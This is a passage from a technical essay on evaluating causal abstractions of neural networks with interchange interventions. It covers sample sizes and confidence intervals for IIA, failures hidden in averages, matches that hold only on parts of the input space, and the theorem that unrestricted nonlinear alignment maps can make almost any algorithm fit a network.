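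At p = 0.1, a swap changes about 26 of the 256 units, so the network probably still predicts the base image's digit in most cases, and a smaller network can pass by recognizing that digit too. The score of 0.954 for a random half is consistent with this. But swapping half the units mixes two images heavily and may put the network into states that no image produces, so the low scores there aren't necessarily more accurate, and a researcher should report the scores at both swap rates.

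Concentrating on likely failures took more samples than plain random sampling in both tests. To show that an IIA of about 0.55 was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 samples, and a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. To certify an IIA of about 0.92 as at least 0.90, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 and the learning sampler 3,800. Failures were common in both tests, so random sampling found many of them anyway. The experiment doesn't show how much the learning sampler would help with failures that occur once in ten thousand swaps, where it should help most.

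A second experiment tests five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Each circuit has 3 to 13 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores these heads' activations from the original prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name returns, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972 on 2,000 samples. The betting margin was about 0.5 points, compared with 7 for the simpler sequence.

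With betting, it took 357 samples to certify the 13-head circuit at 0.95 or higher, and 840 to certify the 3-head circuit. Five different circuits for the same behavior have sound certificates, so a precise score shows how much preference each circuit restores, but not which one best describes how the model does the task.

### Size and width

The size of a test is the number of pairs. Its width is the range of cases that the two distributions can produce. All the intervals above depend on size, whereas exposing a wrong label depends on whether the test includes discriminating pairs. If these occur at rate D, the probability of drawing at least one in n independent draws is

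$$1 - (1 - D)^n.$$

| Rate D | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a wrong label fails on a fraction D of pairs, a researcher needs about 3/D pairs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure, or 3,000 pairs when D is 0.001. The researcher could still overlook the failure, because the label would score about 99.9%. A test with 18,400 pairs would contain about 18 failures, and the researcher could correctly certify an IIA of at least 98% for the wrong label. The researcher has to examine those 18 pairs one by one for something they have in common to find evidence that the label is wrong.

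When D is 0, there are no failures to examine. In the equal-inputs puzzle, 18,400 swaps with only (0,0) and (1,1) as sources would give an IIA of 100%, with a margin of error of at most one point. Another 18,400 such swaps would only shrink that margin, while a single swap with (0,1) as the source would show that the label is wrong.

Failure-directed sampling cannot supply that swap either, because its weights are proportional to Π. If Π gives the source (0,1) zero probability, a failure on that source has zero weight and the score stays at 100%. A researcher who finds such a failure should report it separately and widen Π. The digits experiment has the same limitation, because swapping each of 256 units with probability 0.1 essentially never swaps half of them at once. More samples at p = 0.1 would not have revealed the low scores at p = 0.5.

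*Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges this limitation by distinguishing estimation from identification. Its intervals estimate the size of the average but don't establish whether the high-level model "captures the causal structure of interest". When testing is limited, a researcher who already has a margin of error of a few points will usually learn more from a hundred pairs of a new kind than from ten thousand more like those already tested.

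### What an average hides

Even a wide test can hide a failure if the failing cases are rare. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model, alongside the average. Examining these inputs revealed serious failures in published circuits for indirect object identification and for completing program documentation, but no significant failures in a third circuit, which picks a year later than a given one.

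Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split the prompts by whether the model answered correctly. They tested four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set, the model made only 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that disagreed with the model on all 225 would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement.

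Such a gap could arise partly because models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. Some gaps on other tasks shrank, but all those for indirect object identification remained. Adding omitted attention heads back to the published circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. The original circuit had a high average even though it left out parts of the model that help determine its output.

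These results are about circuits, but they matter for IIA because the circuits did worst on wrong answers, and filters like the one in *MIB* discard every pair with a wrong answer. These filters can also remove most of the data. On one set of school science questions, Gemma-2 was wrong on 430 of 1,119 examples. If a researcher paired such questions at random, only about 38% of the pairs would survive, and the IIA would describe only those pairs.

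### What to report

A reader needs more information to interpret an IIA. For example, in the network that computes "(o1 and o2) or o3", the researcher has labelled a site as the output y, but the site carries o3. A full report of the test could look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | Bases: all 8 inputs, equally likely |
| Intervention distribution | Sources: all 8 inputs, equally likely; whole site swapped |
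| Chance level | 53%, the score of an idle site |
| Unpatched accuracy | 100% without swaps; no pairs discarded |
| IIA with interval | 81% ± 2 points at 95% confidence; 4,612 pairs, number fixed in advance |
| Worst subgroup | 25% ± 7 points, for the source with o1 and o2 true and o3 false |

If the researcher checked the results while still running interventions, the interval should come from a confidence sequence. If the site was chosen as the best of many, the report should give the number of candidates and state whether the final pairs were new. It should also define agreement, because definitions differ. *MIB* accepts any continuation that contains the expected letter after a space, while Chang and colleagues require the model's top-ranked token to be exactly that letter.

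Chang and colleagues also report separate scores for pairs in which the source changes the variable and pairs in which it doesn't. In the example, the wrong label scores 70% on pairs where the swap should change the output and 91% on the others.

Choosing subgroups takes some thought because failures often cluster in particular regions of the input space. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to search for regions where a match holds throughout. Subgroups also contain fewer pairs. Each of the eight sources in the example appears in about 576 pairs, and the 7-point margin allows for the researcher picking the worst of the eight. This row is still the most informative in the table. In the source that fails, y is true only because o1 and o2 are both true, and copying the site usually doesn't carry that over. The researcher can conclude that the site is missing "o1 and o2", and test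 the site again as o3.

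## Matches that hold on only part of the input space

To report a worst subgroup, a researcher has to choose which subgroups to check, and with a language model the choice is rarely obvious. The swaps can help, especially when the score is neither high nor at chance. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a match on which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or could be "completely misleading". The score alone is not enough to tell, because the failures may be scattered evenly over the inputs or concentrated in part of them. For example, a match that is perfect among 84% of the inputs, and fails whenever the base or the source comes from the other 16%, also scores about 70%, because 0.84² is 0.71.

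### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a four-step method for telling these cases apart.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site, either with DAS or by copying whole activation vectors.
3. Run the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs in a sample. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the output that the algorithm predicts, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
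4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and apply it to new inputs.

At least 98% of the pairs in a group must be connected. Requiring every pair to be connected could let one failed swap break up an otherwise good group. Finding the largest such group is too slow in general, so the search is greedy. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the highest share of connected pairs, until any addition would bring that share below 98%. The largest group found becomes the first "bucket", and the search can then continue among the remaining inputs.

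The density is the share of pairs that are connected. It is stricter than IIA because both directions have to succeed. If each direction succeeds 90% of the time and the two are independent, the density is 81%.

The first experiment uses the earlier task, whose output is "(o1 and o2) or o3". Each of the three inputs is a comparison between two of six tokens. For example, o3 is true if the second and fourth tokens are the same. A version of GPT-2 Small trained on this task got 99.7% of test cases right. The researchers pretended not to know the intermediate steps and searched only for the output y. DAS found a near-perfect site at the end of the prompt and an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. This is close to the 81% calculated for a site that carries o3 but is mislabeled as y.

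Sorting the inputs showed that "o1 and o2" was false in the large group and true in the rest. When it is false, y equals o3, so copying o3 has the same effect as copying y. When it is true, y is True whatever o3 is. Only swaps between the two groups can fail, and by exact calculation half of them do.

The result also suggested adding a separate variable for "o1 and o2". DAS found a nearly perfect site for this variable, and an earlier site with a weaker score. When the researchers sorted the inputs again at the weaker site, o1 was always false in one group, which suggested that o1 was the next missing variable. Starting from the output alone, they worked back to the full algorithm. They could also rule out "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answer on every input.

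### The positional account of entity binding

The second experiment concerns entity binding, which is how a language model keeps track of which things belong together. After reading that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a model can answer who loves pie. Until recently, the usual explanation was positional, meaning that the model identifies pie as part of the second pair and then retrieves the name in that pair.

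In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this against two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find the word paired with it. In the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a previously retrieved pointer to the answer.

They designed pairs of inputs that separate all three. In the base input of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the activations at the last token from the source into the base.

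| What the copied activations carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position in the question (second pair) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Since "pie" is also the source's answer, this pair cannot distinguish a pointer from the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore also tested a source whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the base. Copying the activations did not make the model output "cod", as we would expect if they held a pointer, because the base had nothing for it to point to. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could output a word missing from the base.

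In lists of twenty groups of items, position controlled the output almost alone at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs, and many of the others were items close to the predicted position. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the strongest earlier evidence for the positional account came from lists of two or three groups, which have hardly any middle, so researchers had tested the account almost entirely where it holds.

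*Bucketing the Good Apples* repeats the positional test in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with lists of ten groups and 512 prompts that the model answered correctly. Only 24% of the pairs were connected. Without anyone specifying that position in the list mattered, the search found a well-connected group that consisted mainly of questions about the first three positions and the last one. The remaining prompts were mostly questions about the fourth to ninth positions.

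Two classifiers then predicted which new prompts belonged in the good group, one using the queried position and the other using features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Classifier's information | IIA in the predicted group | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

These scores are impressive because the variable takes different values within the group. If the four positions are equally common, the queried position differs between the base and the source in three quarters of the pairs, and a site with no effect would pass only the remaining quarter. The better score for autoencoder features suggests that "first three or last" is a slightly rough description of where the match holds.

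### Groups in which nothing changes

In the third experiment, the researchers used questions from RAVEL to look for a site in Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city. They trained it with MDAS, the version of DAS designed to also preserve a city's other attributes, but held-out IIA was only 14.3%. About 10% of the pairs were connected. Sorting produced a group of mostly English-speaking cities and a group of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder with very low IIA.

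Within the English group, the base and the source have the same language, so even an idle site would pass. An idle site would therefore produce this kind of sorting, with one group for each common language, so the sorting does not show that the site carries the language for English and Spanish. An idle site would also leave only a small share of the pairs connected. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking, for example, pairs of them would make up 9% of all pairs.

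*Bucketing the Good Apples* interprets the result as a failure of MDAS, which isolated the language from other attributes only by losing most of the information about the language. That seems right, mainly because swaps between languages fail. The 98% inside each group adds almost no evidence for this interpretation.

The same problem affects part of the logic experiment. When "o1 and o2" is true, the output never varies, so the second group's high IIA is not evidence for any label. In the second round, every input in the group has o1 false, so "o1 and o2" is false too. This group is still somewhat informative because it leaves out the inputs with o1 true and o2 false. If the site were idle, the group could have been larger, with those inputs and all others that make "o1 and o2" false.

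A researcher should therefore calculate the chance level separately for each group. In the English and Spanish groups, it is close to 100%.

### Combining partial algorithms

If one algorithm describes a network well on some inputs and another does so on others, a researcher can join them into one. Pîslar and colleagues do this by dividing the inputs into regions and giving each region its own algorithm. Their main example is a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. A combined algorithm might say that the network starts with x + y when x is small, starts with y + z when x is of medium size, and adds all three at once when x is large:

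$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + z & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ x + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } x > 6 \end{cases}$$

The variable P_XY holds x + y, P_YZ holds y + z, and P_XYZ holds the complete sum. Only the variable for the current region is active.

The last case is special. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum says nothing about how the network adds, so it is trivially faithful. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that no other algorithm explains. They then measure a combined algorithm by its faithfulness, which is IIA, and by its strength:

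$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while using one substantive algorithm for every input gives a strength of one but usually lower faithfulness. The researcher chooses a minimum faithfulness, and a greedy search looks for the largest set of inputs on which some candidate algorithm meets it. The search then removes those inputs and repeats on the rest.

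Combining algorithms helped most at high faithfulness. In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluates expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every algorithm covered all the inputs, whether combined or not, so that threshold could not distinguish between the candidates.

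Coverage of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the search chooses the regions and scores them on the same 64 inputs, and adding more candidate algorithms gives it more chances to find a lucky fit. Second, it scores each algorithm only on swaps between inputs in the same region. In the logic task, those swaps never fail, so the false label y would have perfect faithfulness in both groups and a combined coverage of 100%. The test would omit every swap that could show that the label is false. A combined algorithm should therefore also specify what happens when the base comes from one region and the source from another.

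### When the region is itself a coincidence

A search that selects inputs because the match holds on them will nearly always find some. These experiments allowed groups as small as two inputs, so a single pair that matched by chance would have been enough. The size of the group is therefore part of the evidence about whether a match is accidental.

Graph theory gives a rough estimate of how large a fully connected group can arise by chance. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each pair among 512 prompts is connected. *Finding Dense Subgraphs in G(n, 1/2)* (Das Sarma, Deshpande and Kannan, 2008) gives a formula that puts the largest such group at 11 or 12 members, almost certainly. If only 24% of the pairs are connected, a similar calculation gives seven or eight. Four of the ten list positions would account for about 200 of the 512 prompts, so chance connections cannot explain a group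 that contains most of those 200.

The results of real swaps don't behave like coin tosses, and an idle site can produce very large groups. A better baseline than coin tosses is to rerun the entire search at an idle site or in a random subspace and compare the groups.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used a baseline of this kind for circuits. They grouped prompts by which of the model's connections mattered most for each one, found a circuit for each group, and compared the results with those from random groups. They first tested seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Their groups produced circuits that clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For pairs with subtler differences, their method was not consistently better than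 random grouping.

The classifier in the fourth step also offers some protection. A group assembled from lucky pairs has no boundary to learn, so a classifier trained on it should not be able to pick out new inputs on which swaps succeed. The entity-binding experiment passes this test, because the 90% and 98% are IIA scores within the groups that the classifiers predicted. The evidence from the language experiment is weaker. A classifier assigned cities to the right group 90% of the time, which shows that the model's activations distinguish English-speaking cities from others, but not that the site carries the language.

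Even a classifier that separates the groups well cannot show that the label is right. In the logic task, two classifiers learned the boundary between the groups well, one from the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 and the other from autoencoder features. But the discrimination rate between y and o3 is zero in the large group, so new inputs from that group would still fit the wrong label.

This is a general danger of the method, because a wrong label succeeds wherever it agrees with the right one. A search for inputs on which the label succeeds therefore tends to collect inputs that cannot show it is wrong. The expressions with X and Y are another example. Let X′ be the value of X after an optional "not". On the 32 inputs in which X is True, knowing whether the "not" is there is equivalent to knowing X′. A site that carries one of these variables will therefore match the other perfectly on half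 of all inputs.

A network can perform the same computation on two groups of inputs even when search methods find a different circuit for each group. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied only how common the words in a copying task were. The search methods returned different circuits for different word frequencies, but the circuits carried out the same computation.

### When a limited match is lawful

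Woodward's account of invariance allows a generalization to hold over a limited domain, and researchers have similarly proposed stating the conditions under which an explanation of a network holds. The results above suggest that such a condition must pick out a region of inputs where the variable takes different values and where swaps can separate it from rival variables. The researcher should also be able to tell whether a new input belongs to the region without first running the swaps, because if the region is defined as the inputs where the swaps succeed, the match holds there by definition.

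The claim "this site carries y when 'o1 and o2' is false" meets the last requirement but doesn't distinguish y from o3. The label o3 fits both groups without a condition, so the condition on y is only a sign that y is the wrong label.

The positional account does much better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pairs give a different prediction for each rival, and a reader can check a prompt's position in the list at a glance. There is also an explanation for the boundary. They found that the model's activations separate the first and last positions clearly but overlap for those in the middle, so a position copied from the middle of a list is a blurred signal. They turned this into a formula for how strongly the model favors the i-th item as its answer:

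$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the list positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and the weights w set each signal's strength. The lexical and reflexive terms each favor one item. The positional term is a bell curve around i_P, and its width σ depends on the position. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

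The formula covers the whole list, so it no longer needs the condition "at the ends". In the middle of the list, where the positional account fails, the formula predicts a mixture of answers. A limited match is often a step toward an algorithm like this, and where the match stops holding shows which variable to add.

The boundaries of a match can also shift with the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results with twelve phrasings of the sentences, but filler text between the items changed them. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first item. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied a related task in which the model reads that an object has left a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected boxes other than the one named, but this effect shrank or vanished when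 the prompt began with two worked examples. The boundary "the first three positions and the last" therefore describes lists of ten items in one prompt format.

Sometimes it is better to accept an imperfect match than to narrow the claim. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as equal. A researcher could write this exception into the algorithm and get a perfect match. But the simpler algorithm lets us explain the network's wrong answer as a mistake about those two objects, and we lose that explanation if the exception is part of the algorithm. If a researcher keeps adding exceptions, the algorithm will eventually become a list of past results that can't be used to predict what the network will do on the next input.

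A good way to test a proposed boundary is to predict the results on both sides of it before running new swaps. For the positional account, a researcher could run a swap using a source with a question about the second item in a list of ten, then move that item to sixth place and repeat the swap. If the account is right, the first swap will usually succeed and the second will usually fail. If both succeed, the boundary is in the wrong place, even though IIA has gone up.

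## How a flexible map can make any algorithm fit

When a match scores badly, a researcher can either narrow the claim to the inputs on which it holds or keep all the inputs and give the alignment map more freedom. A rotation only turns a layer's coordinates, but a nonlinear map can also bend and stretch them, so it can pick out variables that no rotation would reach, including some that the network never computes. In a July 2025 preprint, Sutter and colleagues proved that a map with no limits can match essentially any algorithm to any network. They make the same claims in the abstract of the final version, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

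### Swapping through a nonlinear map

An alignment map φ rewrites a layer's activations h as an equally long list of new coordinates, and the site consists of k of them. A swap works as in distributed alignment search (DAS), with φ in place of the rotation and its inverse φ⁻¹ to translate the result back into ordinary activations:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(P\,\varphi(h_s) + (I-P)\,\varphi(h_b)\big).$$

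P keeps the site's coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. In the formula, φ can be any invertible map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of how much an invertible map can change. A system has four true-or-false inputs and two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first two inputs are equal. D2 computes the whole answer to the hierarchical equality task in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. The standard algorithm instead computes Y1 and Y2, which record whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are, and then compares them. The map sets Y1 to D1 and makes Y2 true when D1 and D2 have the same value, which happens exactly when the last two inputs are equal. The map is invertible because D1 and D2 can also be worked out from Y1 and Y2, and under it the system counts as an implementation of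 the standard algorithm.

A swap shows where the comparison takes place. Suppose only the first pair is equal in the base and only the last pair is equal in the source. D2 is False in both runs, because both correct answers are False. Y2 is False in the base and True in the source, so copying it from the source into the base makes Y1 and Y2 both True. To translate this back, the inverse map has to set D2 to the same value as D1, which is True. The system then outputs True, which matches the algorithm's output. But since D2 was False in both runs, its new value was not copied from either one. The inverse map produced it by comparing Y1 with Y2, which is the step we were meant to look for in the system.

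The formal theory does not rule out such flexible maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that any invertible redescription of a causal model is an exact transformation of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that these redescriptions also compose with other exact transformations, so an algorithm that matches a network also matches the redescribed network.

### The theorem and its assumptions

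According to the theorem, if an algorithm and a network meet the five conditions below, some invertible map makes every interchange intervention succeed, whatever the base and source.

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be arbitrary real numbers.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
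3. Every output is reachable from every layer. In other words, for each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network rank that output strictly first.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The fifth condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. This limit helps little, because researchers use interchange interventions to choose between algorithms that already give those answers.

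The second condition matters most. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, meet it with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. Other networks may not. The handmade equality network breaks the condition because it subtracts one shape from another, so its hidden activations are all zeros whenever the shapes within each pair are equal. For example, the bases could be (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) and (square, square, triangle, triangle), and the source (pentagon, square, triangle, triangle). If the algorithm's variable is the identity of the first object, copying "pentagon" into the first base should leave the output at True, and copying it into the second should change the output to False. But the two bases have identical activations in the hidden layer, so any swap in that layer gives the same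 output for both. No map can pass both tests, because the layer doesn't preserve the first object's identity.

The third condition could also fail, because a language model may have words it can never rank first. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models can produce all their outputs in practice.

### How the proof works

The proof builds the map as a lookup table. One example is a tiny network that mixes two inputs, p and q, across its hidden neurons H1 and H2. It outputs True when H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only if p and q are both 1. An algorithm that first computes E ("p equals q") and then outputs "E and p" is right on all four inputs, although nothing in the network checks whether p equals q. Pairing each of the four base inputs with each of the four source inputs gives 16 swaps. An idle site passes 12 of them, and the best single direction passes 14.

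An unrestricted map can pass all 16 swap tests. We give each input a code number: 0.1 for (0,0), 0.2 for (0,1), 0.3 for (1,0) and 0.4 for (1,1). The map sends each input's activations to its code number written twice, so the activations for (1,0) become (0.3, 0.3). The first coordinate is the site. After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source and the second identifies the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would output. We then choose activations that make the network produce that output.

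| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's output | Activations the map returns | H1 + H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | (0.1, 0.3) | True | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | (0.4, 0.3) | True | (1, 2) | 3 |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | (0.1, 0.4) | True | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (0.2, 0.3) | False | (0, 1) | 1 |

The other eight swaps between different inputs should all give False, so the map can return any eight unused activations whose sums are each below 1.8. The four swaps of an input with itself change nothing. IIA is therefore 100%, but only because we ran the algorithm on every pair and stored the answers in the map.

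The general proof follows the same steps. Since no two inputs share activations, the map can write a unique code for each input into every coordinate. A swap then creates a combination that no ordinary run produces, so the map can send it to any unused activations. By the third condition, some activations lead to the required output. Networks are continuous, so all activations close enough to these also lead to it, and there are uncountably many of them. There are only countably many combinations, so there are always enough unused activations. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

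Like Putnam's grouping of a rock's states, this map depends on choosing each correspondence after the fact. It can send two almost identical activations to completely different places. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from data.

### What flexible maps learn in practice

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether gradient descent finds maps that do the same job. They started with a three-layer network, with 16 neurons per layer, that solved hierarchical equality almost perfectly. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best groups of them, and the linear map is the kind that DAS learns. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, each layer of which splits the coordinates into two halves, u and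 v, and computes

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u').$$

F and G are small neural networks. They can be as complicated as we like, because we can always undo the layer by subtracting G(u′) from v′ to recover v, and then subtracting F(v) from u′ to recover u. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. The later layers therefore no longer serve as a control, because a RevNet can apparently produce a match in any layer.

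On networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most flexible maps still scored above 80%, probably because the map did the task itself. A random network scrambles its inputs but largely preserves the information in them. A flexible map can unscramble the objects, compare them, store the result at the site, and, after the swap, return activations that trigger the right output. Memorization cannot explain the scores, because the objects in this task are random vectors and Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on 10,000 new pairs, whose objects were not in the map's training data.

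These networks fall outside the theorem, because their inputs are real numbers and they don't solve the task. But the proof needs the fifth condition only for runs without a swap, where the map has no influence on the output. IIA is computed on runs with a swap, and when the base and the source differ, the map can produce activations that lead to the right answer even if the network's own answer to the base is wrong.

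Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the algorithm for indirect object identification that has one variable for the order of the names. The site was half of the middle layer's coordinates. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, but the researchers matched the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored somewhat lower, so training made the algorithm harder to match in these two models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models compress their activations into a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

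They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. A researcher could not have told from the RevNet's scores alone when the model learned the task. Simpler maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

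A failed search with a flexible map is also weak evidence, because the searches were somewhat erratic. For the untrained 31M model, the error plateaued, then dropped suddenly after 6,000 of roughly 7,800 steps, so someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported no match. Among five versions of the 410M model trained from different random starts, one learned the task but gave a poor match even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the search well enough.

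### A thousand interventions or a million

One algorithm for hierarchical equality did not fit with any of the maps tested. It carries the identity of the first object through to the last step, and its IIA on new pairs stayed near 50% whether the map was the identity, linear or nonlinear. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues investigated.

Since the theorem establishes only that a map exists, they first measured IIA on the same interventions they had used to fit the map. With the usual 1,280,000 training interventions, the RevNet's IIA still did not exceed 0.55. They then repeated the search with the same network, algorithm and kind of map but only 1,000 interventions, and IIA on those interventions rose above 0.99.

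Next they checked whether the network had lost the first object's identity, as the handmade network does. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations, and this held in ten repetitions. The network had therefore kept the information, but the smallest distances between activations show that the information had become hard to use.

| | Any two inputs | Inputs that differ in Y1 or Y2 |
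|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The two distances differ by a factor of about two at the input. This factor grows to 45 by the third layer because the network has pushed together inputs with the same two equalities. To recover the first object, a map would have to separate activations that are very close together. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was too small to do this for more than a million interventions. The timing supports this conclusion, since the RevNet partly matched this algorithm early in training, especially in the third layer, and the match faded in the second half of training.

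The 0.99 is therefore best explained as memorization, and a little arithmetic shows why the size of the set exposes it. Suppose a map can memorize the answers to m interventions and is right half the time on the rest. On a training set of n interventions, where n is at least m, its score is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{m + \tfrac12(n-m)}{n} = \frac12 + \frac{m}{2n}.$$

For a map that can memorize 5,000 answers, this gives the following scores.

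| Training interventions | IIA on the same interventions |
|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 100% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 52.5% |
| 1,280,000 | 50.2% |

By the same formula, a score of 0.55 on 1,280,000 interventions means that the RevNet memorized at most 128,000 answers. A lawful match would score about the same in every row. Refitting the map on training sets of several sizes is therefore a simple check, and a score that falls as the training set grows is a warning that the match may be accidental. The check matters most for experiments with small training sets. A single direction fitted on 400 examples, as in Arora and colleagues' experiments, can memorize little, but a RevNet fitted on so few could score perfectly for almost any algorithm.

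However, the check detects only maps that store answers, not maps that compute them. In the same experiments, the RevNet still matched the two-equality algorithm to an untrained network on new pairs, even with 1,280,000 interventions. A map can learn a general rule for whether two vectors are equal, and that rule works equally well on a thousand pairs and a million. A larger counterfactual set even helps the map learn the rule.

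### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response is to forbid nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their triviality result does not apply to linear maps, and Muratore and Mathis keep to linear maps partly for this reason. Muratore and Mathis also argue that a linear swap moves the activations only within a subspace, so the experimenter can compare the size of an edit with that of the changes ordinary swaps produce.

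The restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Researchers have three competing main hypotheses about this. The first is that individual neurons carry meaningful variables, and the earliest interchange interventions relied on it. The second, which DAS relies on, is the linear representation hypothesis that variables occupy linear subspaces, which may run across many neurons. The third is that a network may store variables in any way at all, because its computations are nonlinear.

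Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence against the linear hypothesis, such as findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are less of a problem for DAS than they appear. A circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional linear site can copy the day of the week from one run to another. Sutter and colleagues also mention a version of the hypothesis that allows features with several dimensions. DAS does have trouble when a variable exists only in the relation between two others, like Y2 in the example with D1 and D2, because no direction in the plane of D1 and D2 carries Y2.

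In that example, a linear search would correctly find nothing, because the system never uses Y2. But we could add a component that computes whether D1 and D2 agree and passes the result to the output. Y2 would then be a real step in the computation, and the linear search would still miss it. We want to know whether the network or the map decodes the variable. Requiring a linear map is a proxy for this. It limits how much decoding the map can do, but it also makes the search miss any variable that the network itself decodes in a nonlinear way.

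A theory of which variables become linear during training would give researchers a better reason to rely on the restriction. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works toward one by deriving exact solutions for how these representations develop. Until such a theory covers large language models, the choice of map rests on a hypothesis that the experiment cannot test, because a search limited to linear sites cannot find any other kind.

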